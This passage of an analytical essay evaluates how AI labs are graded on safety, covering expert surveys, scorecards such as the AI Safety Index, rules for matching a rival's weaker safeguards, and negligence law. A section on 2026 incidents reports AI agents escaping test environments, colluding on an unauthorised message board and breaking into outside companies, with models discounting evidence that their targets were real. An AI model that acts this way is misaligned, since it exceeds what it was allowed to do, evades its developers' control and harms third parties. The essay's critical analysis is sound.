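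| Tyre: pause decision by people without equity | Yes | Yes, if the lab publishes its rules | No | No |
| Tyre: kept promises and safe releases | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Ideal Anthropic: better alignment research | Unclear what it would do | Partly | No | No |
| Ideal Anthropic: frank warnings and support for regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ideal Anthropic: not speeding up the race | Yes | Roughly | Yes, possibly the company itself | Partly |
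| Stein-Perlman: publishing the Trust agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stein-Perlman: outside testing before release | Yes, with willing testers | Yes | Disputed | No |

A critic who blames a particular lab for lacking a two-year lead can be accused of the nirvana fallacy. A company that guards its secrets and tests its models carefully isn't at fault for having a competitor only six months behind. Safety may still require a two-year lead, though that would be a bad reason to tell a lab to speed up. Yudkowsky mostly uses the requirement to explain why no project was good enough.

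The demand for better alignment research is too vague to act on until someone specifies which research, though it isn't utopian. The demand for an alignment mindset has a similar problem, because Yudkowsky knows whom he would trust but can't tell a lab how to find more such people.

The charge fails against nearly everything Tyre and Stein-Perlman ask for, because a lab's leaders could give public warnings, let people without shares decide whether to pause, and publish the Trust's rules without waiting for anyone else. It also fails against the demand that Anthropic stop pushing the frontier. A company can fall behind or close, and the commenters at least began to discuss what would follow if Anthropic did. Anthropic may have a good reply to that demand, but the reply has to address the consequences of meeting it.

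These lists leave out costs much more often than they demand the impossible. The only cost given in dollars is in a footnote where Tyre imagines a company that trains and studies nothing more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He tentatively guesses that it could learn most of what people need to know about how training shapes behaviour for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and probably not billions. This is a serious challenge to any lab that says it needs frontier models for its safety research. The best reply is that what researchers learn from weak models may not hold for strong ones. One of Tyre's readers compared doing research during a pause to trying to make a Boeing 787's jet engines more reliable with only Second World War propeller planes to work on. But this doubt applies to some research more than to the rest, so a lab that raises it should be able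 to say which of its results it could not have got from an older model.

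## Expert surveys and watchdog scorecards

Yudkowsky, Tyre and Stein-Perlman each drew up their own requirements, which a lab can dismiss as one person's opinion. A list that dozens of experts support, or a grade from a panel of professors, is harder to dismiss. But whoever produces the grade still has to choose the items, decide what counts as evidence, score each item and combine the scores. A different choice at any of these steps can change a lab's grade even when the lab has not changed.

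### Fifty practices and fifty-one experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied. About half of them worked at such companies, and most of the rest were academics or worked at think tanks and nonprofits. The experts rated up to 50 statements, such as "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

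Every practice had majority support except telling other labs before deploying a powerful model, which about 42% of the experts favoured. On average, 85.2% of them agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. All but one of the respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, hire red teams and restrict how people use it.

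Company employees supported the practices more strongly overall (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). But they gave less support than other respondents to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9), and less than academics to notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5). Perhaps people find it easier to support a practice that wouldn't stop their own work. With only 51 respondents, though, neither of the last two differences was statistically significant.

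The median respondent to Schuett and colleagues' survey finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, and they suspect that respondents agreed so much partly because the statements were abstract. The statements also didn't specify when a lab should adopt each practice, so one expert may have meant this year and another shortly before AGI.

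None of this shows that a lab could afford all 50 practices, because nobody had to choose among them. Suppose a lab can pay for only two of three things: outside audits, better security and longer testing. One expert recommends audits and security, another security and testing, and a third audits and testing. A survey would find that two of the three experts support each practice, even though none of them recommended all three and the lab couldn't pay for all three. In the notation used earlier, each practice can be part of some option in F(c) even if no option in F(c) contains them all.

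Practices can also conflict. The respondents supported military-grade information security (1.4) and, less strongly, letting researchers from other labs examine powerful models before release (0.7). A lab can probably do some of both, but each additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak it. The inspections' value therefore depends on how the lab handles security, and separate ratings of each practice can't capture this.

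Some of the experts discussed the obstacles at a workshop in May 2023. They pointed out that a company might accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its rivals did too, and that lawyers could use a company's published risk assessments against it in court. The survey didn't measure these costs.

A more recent exercise on how to evaluate AI models used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see summaries of one another's views in between. According to *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rounds are over but the organisers are still writing up the results. Some of the people who grade companies still cite the 2023 survey as support for their criteria.

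### From a list to a grade

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's RSP. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partly addressing it, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A company that writes "we may consider" gets less credit than one that writes "we will".

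*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) instead uses seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. Narrow criteria like SaferAI's are easier for outsiders to check, and a company can see exactly what it has to fix, but it can also raise its score by adding the right sentences to a document.

The scores then have to become one number. A scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published shows the arithmetic for a set of criteria like SaferAI's. Anthropic got 50% for covering the known risks and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. These two criteria have equal weight, so its score for known risks was

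0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

Risk identification is a quarter of the total grade. Within it, known risks count for 40% and the search for unknown risks for 20%. Anthropic scored 0% on the search for unknown risks and 28% on risk identification as a whole, so it must have scored about 40% on the remaining part.

Multiplying the weights shows how much a company gains from each improvement. Perfect coverage of known risks is worth 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5% of the total. A perfect method for the company's own search for unknown risks is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 2.5%, half as much. Someone who expects the worst danger to be a surprise would give the search more weight, and would give all five companies on the sheet lower grades, because none scored above 3% for its search.

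### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, covering much more than written policies.

The Institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June, mostly from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't.

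Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the labs. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, using a fixed scale rather than ranking the labs against each other, and chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

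| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
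| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

On this scale an A is worth 4.0 and a B is worth 3.0, with about a third of a point for a plus or minus. The letters round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 just misses the C+ that starts at 2.3. (One passage in the full report gives OpenAI a C+ anyway, but the C in the table is correct by the Institute's own boundaries.)

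Existential safety is the weakest domain. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute writes on its web page that "No company exceeds C-", which is true but slightly flatters the companies, because it suggests that at least one of them got a C-. The institute's two-page summary repeats the sentence but also prints the grades, and the best is a D+.

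The reviewers thought even the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy, and that they beat the rest because of their research and their help for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair if interpretability is treated as a complete plan, but detecting a problem can still help a company prevent harm if it then doesn't release the model.

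Averaging the domains gives existential safety surprisingly little weight. Anthropic's D+ in this domain means a score of at least 1.3 but below 1.7, so a zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, which is still a C+. If existential safety counted for half of the grade, Anthropic would have a C. If a company's grade were its lowest domain grade, much as Yudkowsky takes the lower of two grades when projects merge, Anthropic would have a D+.

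The average is a reasonable measure of how a company behaves in general, but it is a poor guide for someone whose main fear is losing control of a powerful AI, because good privacy rules wouldn't make up for that loss.

The choice of indicators is also debatable. They include whether a company answered the Institute's own questions and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A careful company could decline to do either. Yudkowsky and Tyre both treat security as essential, but the Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely publish this.

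The Index grades labs against the Institute's standard rather than on a curve. Anthropic ranks first but gets only a C+, so a reader can see both its lead over rivals and how far it falls below the standard. But the reviewers didn't estimate what a lab would give up by adopting any of the missing practices, so the grade doesn't separate what Anthropic could have done by itself from what its rivals or investors prevented. The grade therefore compares Anthropic with something closer to the unconstrained ideal than the constrained one.

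### The Institute's recommendations

The Institute also suggests how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". These are the main suggestions for the top four:

- Anthropic should restore the pause commitments that it weakened in version 3 of the RSP, use numerical thresholds, put as much effort into preventing problems as into detecting them, and set stricter safeguards for military use.
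- OpenAI should stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, set measurable thresholds, assess the risks of using a model internally before wide internal use begins, and bring its lobbying into line with its safety commitments.
- Google DeepMind should make clear who can halt a release, appoint an executive risk officer, accept independent audits and restore its own pause commitments.
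- Meta should protect whistleblowers better and set up audits of its safety framework.

The advice for most of the others is to publish their first safety framework, and the advice for xAI is to build a substantial safety team.

Most of these suggestions pass the first two steps of the test for complaints about labs, since they describe an alternative that the company itself could carry out. The Institute comes closest to saying how much of a burden they would be with the phrase "relatively modest effort." The phrase is fair for the suggestion to name the person who can halt a release, but it is harder to defend for restoring Anthropic's pause commitments, since people strongly disagree about how much of a burden that would be.

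The suggestion about internal use is probably the most useful one for OpenAI. According to the Institute, the company disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI could have waited for the results and knows how long that would have taken, so a critic can ask it to justify not waiting by giving actual dates.

### Earlier editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in November 2024, covered six companies. The summer 2025 edition added a seventh, and the winter 2025 edition graded eight.

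| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03, which is too small a change to mean anything. If one of five reviewers switched from a B to a C in one of the six domains, the overall score would fall by the same amount (1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.03). The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. It had also added a reviewer and two indicators since December.

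The larger changes are more informative. xAI's score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47. Some of xAI's drop may reflect its failure to answer the survey, which it had always answered before. But the reviewers also criticised its conduct, citing reports that its chatbot Grok mass-produced sexual images of children.

It is hard to explain why Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the edition whose reviewers condemned the company for weakening its pause commitment. One of them wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute imposed no weights, so the reviewers could have decided that other features of the new policy, such as external reviews of the company's risk reports, outweighed the loss. But anyone who regards the promise to pause as the most important part of the RSP would have expected the grade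 to fall, and should be careful about relying on the grade.

### Three scorecards compared

SaferAI also ranks Anthropic first, but narrowly. In the ratings that Stelling and colleagues report, Anthropic scores 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median of the twelve companies is 18%, and the lowest, Cohere, scores 8%. SaferAI openly discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, but that help is still a reason for caution about G42's third place.

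Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is the most useful number in the study. A company that copied every rival's best practice would therefore score 20 points more than Anthropic. If a lab claims that one of these practices is impossible, the fact that another company has already committed to it is good evidence against the claim.

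The peer ceiling may, however, be higher or lower than the constrained ideal. A company that can manage each practice alone may be unable to manage them all together, and a safety-focused company could adopt something that none of its rivals has tried. For example, no company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, but 10% is unlikely to be the best anyone could do.

SaferAI grades companies on their written promises, so its scores can be too low or too high if a company does more or less than it promised. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. They also check whether a framework contains a process but not whether the process is good, so a company can earn marks for a danger threshold that is far too high.

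Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch was a broader project with one author. He relaunched it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), telling readers that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw it as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had answered his earlier requests, asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant and got no answer.

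Stein-Perlman's scorecard helped readers see where companies were weakest. The best company scored 70% for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers. No company scored more than 8% for preparing for models that scheme against their developers, or more than 5% for preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable attackers. A gap that wide doesn't depend much on the exact scoring weights, which he described as "largely judgment calls".

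| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | Stein-Perlman |
| Evidence | Public sources and a company survey | Published safety frameworks | Public information |
| Weights | Each reviewer decides within a domain; domains count equally | Fixed in advance and published | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
| Status | Latest edition July 2026 | Last updated July 2026 | Unmaintained since September 2025 |

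SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, were out of five, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from the four points that would count as strong. The later percentages use a different scale and different evidence, so comparisons with the 2024 ratings need some care. The 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the RSP, which the company has since replaced.

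The scorecards sometimes rank companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a catastrophe could happen and about monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Institute's reviewers also rate Google DeepMind higher. These results are compatible, since Meta can have the more specific document and still do less safety research.

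Agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. The Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the Institute's reviewers might well miss it too.

### The break-ins of 2026

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Still, a company with a better grade ought to behave better, or there is little point in grading it. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the following months provide a test that the reviewers couldn't have seen coming.

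In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during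 testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These four companies are the top four in the Index. The chance of picking exactly those four at random from the nine is 1 in 126, so the pattern is probably not luck. But the leading companies have some of the most capable models and do much more testing for dangerous abilities, so the pattern is not a good reason to conclude that good safety practices cause break-ins. A company that never tests whether its models can hack won't have this kind of accident during a test. If it doesn't monitor its models, it may not notice other accidents either, and if it publishes little, nobody else will hear of them.

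A fair comparison would need the number of tests as well as the number of break-ins. Suppose one lab runs 1,000 hacking tests and has four break-ins, a rate of 0.4%, while another runs ten tests and has none. If the second lab's true rate were 10%, 25 times as high, it would still have a 35% chance of having no break-ins in ten tests (0.9^10), so its clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. The count of break-ins can also mislead, because several break-ins caused by the same faulty setup are closer to one mistake than to several.

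The incidents therefore can't show whether Anthropic deserved to rank above OpenAI, or whether either deserved to rank above Mistral, but they are more informative about the grades themselves. The reviewers gave no company more than a D+ in the domain that includes monitoring and controlling models in internal use, and complained that companies were neglecting the risks of such use. Within weeks, models from all four of the highest-ranked companies had got out of tests that their developers were supposed to control. A lab would now find it difficult to argue that it deserved better than a D+.

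Companies could make the ranking testable by publishing how many such tests they run, how often a model reaches a real system, and how long staff take to notice. The Institute could ask for these figures in its next survey.

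## Grading a lab against its rivals

Comparing a lab with its rivals is the right approach for anyone choosing between existing labs, such as a hospital that wants a chatbot for its patients.

### What rivals are good for

Comparing two labs is easier than measuring how dangerous either of them is. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can give a well-founded figure for the chance that a particular model will cause one. But testers can set two models the same dangerous tasks and see which gives more help. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note in a 2025 GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that the nuclear and transport industries also use relative measures. European transport regulation, for example, includes the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than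 the existing state of the art.

A rival's conduct is also good evidence of what is possible. If one lab lets outsiders test its models before release, another can't claim that no company could do so. The second lab can say it has less money, but outsiders can check that against its accounts. SaferAI's peer ceiling applies the same idea to written policies.

Ranking labs may make them safer. Williams and colleagues point out that a company known for safety may attract customers, business partners and staff more easily. It only has to be visibly safer than its competitors to get these benefits, so labs can gain from improving long before any of them is close to ideal. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on an incentive like this.

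### First place for standing still

A lab graded against its rivals can get a better grade without becoming safer. Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's lead over xAI grew from 1.50 points to 2.01 because xAI's score fell sharply while Anthropic's barely changed.

A lab can even look better against its rivals while getting worse. If the lab in the worked example slips from 45 to 40 while its rivals slip from 30 to 20, its margin grows from 15 to 20, although everybody is now less safe. Keeping the same safeguards also becomes less safe as AI products get more powerful, because those safeguards then have to contain a more dangerous model.

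One remedy is to freeze the baseline, for instance by comparing every lab with the models available in 2023. With rivals frozen at 30, the margin of the lab that slips to 40 falls from 15 to 10, as it should. But a frozen baseline becomes outdated, and being safer than a 2023 company is weak evidence that a lab can handle a 2026 model.

### Clauses for following a rival down

A misleading rank does limited harm if it only flatters a lab, but several AI companies have made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Williams and colleagues found such conditions, some only implicit, in six companies' safety policies as of October 2025.

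| Company | Policy | What it allows or implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | It may adjust security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
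| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

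In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024, promising to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. It has since replaced that clause with the competitor commitments in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it dropped that line in September.

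OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company has to confirm rigorously what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share evidence that it has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy split experts, since OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. But the company was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

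Meta's definition has a strange consequence when two companies release equally capable models. Suppose a terrorist needs one of the two models to build a weapon, and either would work. Neither model is then critical, because the terrorist could carry out the attack with the other one.

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If dangerous users can get what they want from a rival, a lab's refusal may protect very few people, and safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Biologists sometimes argue similarly that if many laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, though they work under much stricter oversight than AI companies do.

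### When matching a rival adds no risk

To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to know that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is hard to establish, and the companies' policies don't explain how the companies would do it.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and testers can't discover them all by using the model. Companies could help by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

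Even with perfect information, matching a rival leaves the risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if dangerous users know about the rival's careless model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, all of them can use the careful lab's model, and only 40 know about the careless one and can get it running. If the careful lab relaxes its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 40 to 100. Williams and colleagues call the conditions about awareness and switching questionable. They also think a second model would probably be of extra use, since models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

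The argument fits accidents less well because their number depends on how many people use a model. If a careless chatbot encourages dangerous delusions in one user in a million, a rival with 100 million users will harm about 100 people. If a lab with as many users copies that rival, the total rises to about 200, and the lab can't say that its users would have been harmed anyway.

Each additional model adds another chance of losing control. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% with two models (1 − 0.99²) and 4.9% with five. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. The clauses are therefore easiest to defend for some kinds of misuse and almost impossible to defend for loss of control, the risk that worries many safety researchers most.

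### The ratchet

Small mistakes about rivals can add up even if every company is honest. Say that all firms start by permitting a risk of 100. In each round, the firms overestimate how lax their rivals are by 10% and relax their own safeguards to match. The permitted risk then rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161, because

100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161

After five rounds, the industry permits about 1.61 times as much risk as it did at the start, although no firm meant to be laxer than the others.

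OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this ratchet. If every firm aimed for 5% less risk than it believed its rivals were permitting, each round would multiply the risk by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, an increase of about 25% over five rounds. The promise would stop the ratchet only if the margin were large enough to offset the error in firms' estimates, which here means aiming about 9% below them.

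The 10% figure is invented, and firms will sometimes make the opposite mistake and underestimate how lax their rivals are. But no matching clause requires them to tighten their own safeguards when they do, so the errors don't cancel out. Commercial pressure also gives every company a reason to believe its competitors are careless.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could slip without any errors. One reckless company could set the standard for every company that matches it, or many companies could each accept an increase in risk too small to matter alone. Ten increases of 3% raise the total by about a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and without a regulator to watch the total, perhaps nobody would notice.

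### The tugs without radios

Courts dealt with similar arguments long before AI. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and a company sued for negligence often replies that it did what everyone in its business does.

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck, and each lost a barge off the coast of New Jersey. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the evening one would probably have persuaded both captains to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. They didn't hear it because the radios on board, which belonged to them and not to the tugs' owner, were broken. Only one towing company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

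In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were still at fault. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may lag behind and "never may set its own tests". He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". This went further than the case required, because some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom to overrule.

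Hand did use the conduct of other tugs as evidence. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing only the milder morning forecast, or something close to it, and he remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts think. The company that supplied its tugs with radios showed that others could have done the same, and Hand noted that a good set was cheap. Careful rivals helped prove that the tugs had fallen short, even though Hand did not accept other companies' carelessness as an excuse. Critics of AI labs can likewise use rivals as evidence without making the average rival the standard.

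### The Hand formula

Hand later wrote down how much care is enough. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left it 21 hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak until it sank with its cargo of flour. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) faulted the barge's owner for his absence. Hand explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips the precautions is negligent if

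B < P × L

Suppose a lab spends $10 million on computing for hacking tests, and monitoring them would add 20%, so B is $2 million. Without monitoring, there is a 5% chance that a model will break into somebody else's systems and do $100 million of damage. P × L is then $5 million, and skipping the monitoring is negligent. If the chance were only 1%, P × L would be $1 million, and the lab could reasonably skip the monitoring.

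Few precautions remove a risk completely, so using the reduction in P is more accurate. If monitoring would cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 2%, it is worth 3% of $100 million, or $3 million, which is still more than it costs.

Rivals don't appear in the formula, but they can affect the numbers in it. A lab that runs a slow test may lose customers to rivals that don't, which raises B. A lab's safeguard prevents less harm if a dangerous user can easily go elsewhere, and OpenAI's clause relies on this. Under the formula, a lab can make that argument only if it estimates how much less harm the safeguard would prevent, and pointing out that a rival is careless isn't enough.

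Courts don't always accept the argument that the harm would have happened anyway, even when it is true. Williams and colleagues describe a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting him in his own mine would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. They add that a company which adopts a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor may be in a particularly bad position, because it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

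Hand said that custom might settle whether a barge needs somebody on board at night, and left the question open. But he also cited an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown Harbor with nobody on board, even though leaving ships empty was the custom there.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured tests are a public nuisance because they endanger the public, and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The announcement doesn't mention a negligence claim, though other plaintiffs have made one against OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida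 becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten counts in Florida's suit are for negligence, and a private plaintiff pleads negligence in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

California's case therefore doesn't directly depend on the Hand formula, but much of it would fit a negligence case. Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. He summarizes the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". That standard doesn't compare OpenAI with its rivals, though "proper" leaves open how much protection is enough.

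Bonta also compares OpenAI with its own statements, alleging that the company broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A lab's promises make a useful baseline because outsiders can read many of them and nobody can call them utopian. However, judging labs by their promises rewards companies for making vague promises or none at all.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson has a point about fairness, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into outside systems during tests. That is a reason to investigate those companies too, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's tests. The reply may even hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every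 major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't bind a Californian court hearing a nuisance claim, but its reasoning is a good answer to the argument that a practice is acceptable because the whole industry shares it.

OpenAI's response to the break-in also suggests what it could have done beforehand. It disclosed the attack on 21 July and announced changes to its safety practices on 18 August, including the monitoring with a 20% overhead. If OpenAI could accept that overhead in August, it probably could have done so in June. The attack may have changed its estimate of P, which would make the same overhead easier to justify. But if Bonta is right about the earlier warning signs, the estimate should have changed sooner.

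### Reasonable care as a third standard

Reasonable care differs from both the rival baseline and the constrained ideal. Unlike the ideal, it counts the lab's spending as a cost in itself. The invented figures below compare three precautions, assuming the lab can afford all of them without cutting more useful safety work.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Do rivals take it? | Rival baseline | Reasonable care | Constrained ideal |
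|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of hacking tests | $2m | $5m | No | Optional | Required | Required |
| Second outside audit | $4m | $3m | No | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Extra filter on answers | $3m | $1m | Yes | Required | Optional | Required |

Reasonable care usually requires more than careless rivals do and less than an ideal actor would do, but the filter shows that it can also require less than rivals already do. Using this standard also answers the objection that critics are utopian, because they have to name a precaution and weigh its burden against its benefit, much as in the four-step test.

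The standard set by rivals works best as a minimum for a safety-motivated lab. A lab that falls below it has failed at something the law expects of every company, but Anthropic would have to exceed it to support its own case for building frontier models.

The standard is usable for break-ins and similar accidents. Companies can count incidents, victims can add up their losses, and engineers know roughly what monitoring costs. It is much less usable for catastrophes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $10 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the precaution is worth $10 billion and skipping it is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth only $100 million. Sensible people disagree about the risks of advanced AI by more than a factor of 100, so applying the formula will often just show where they disagree. Courts also mostly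 act after the damage, which is too late for the worst cases.

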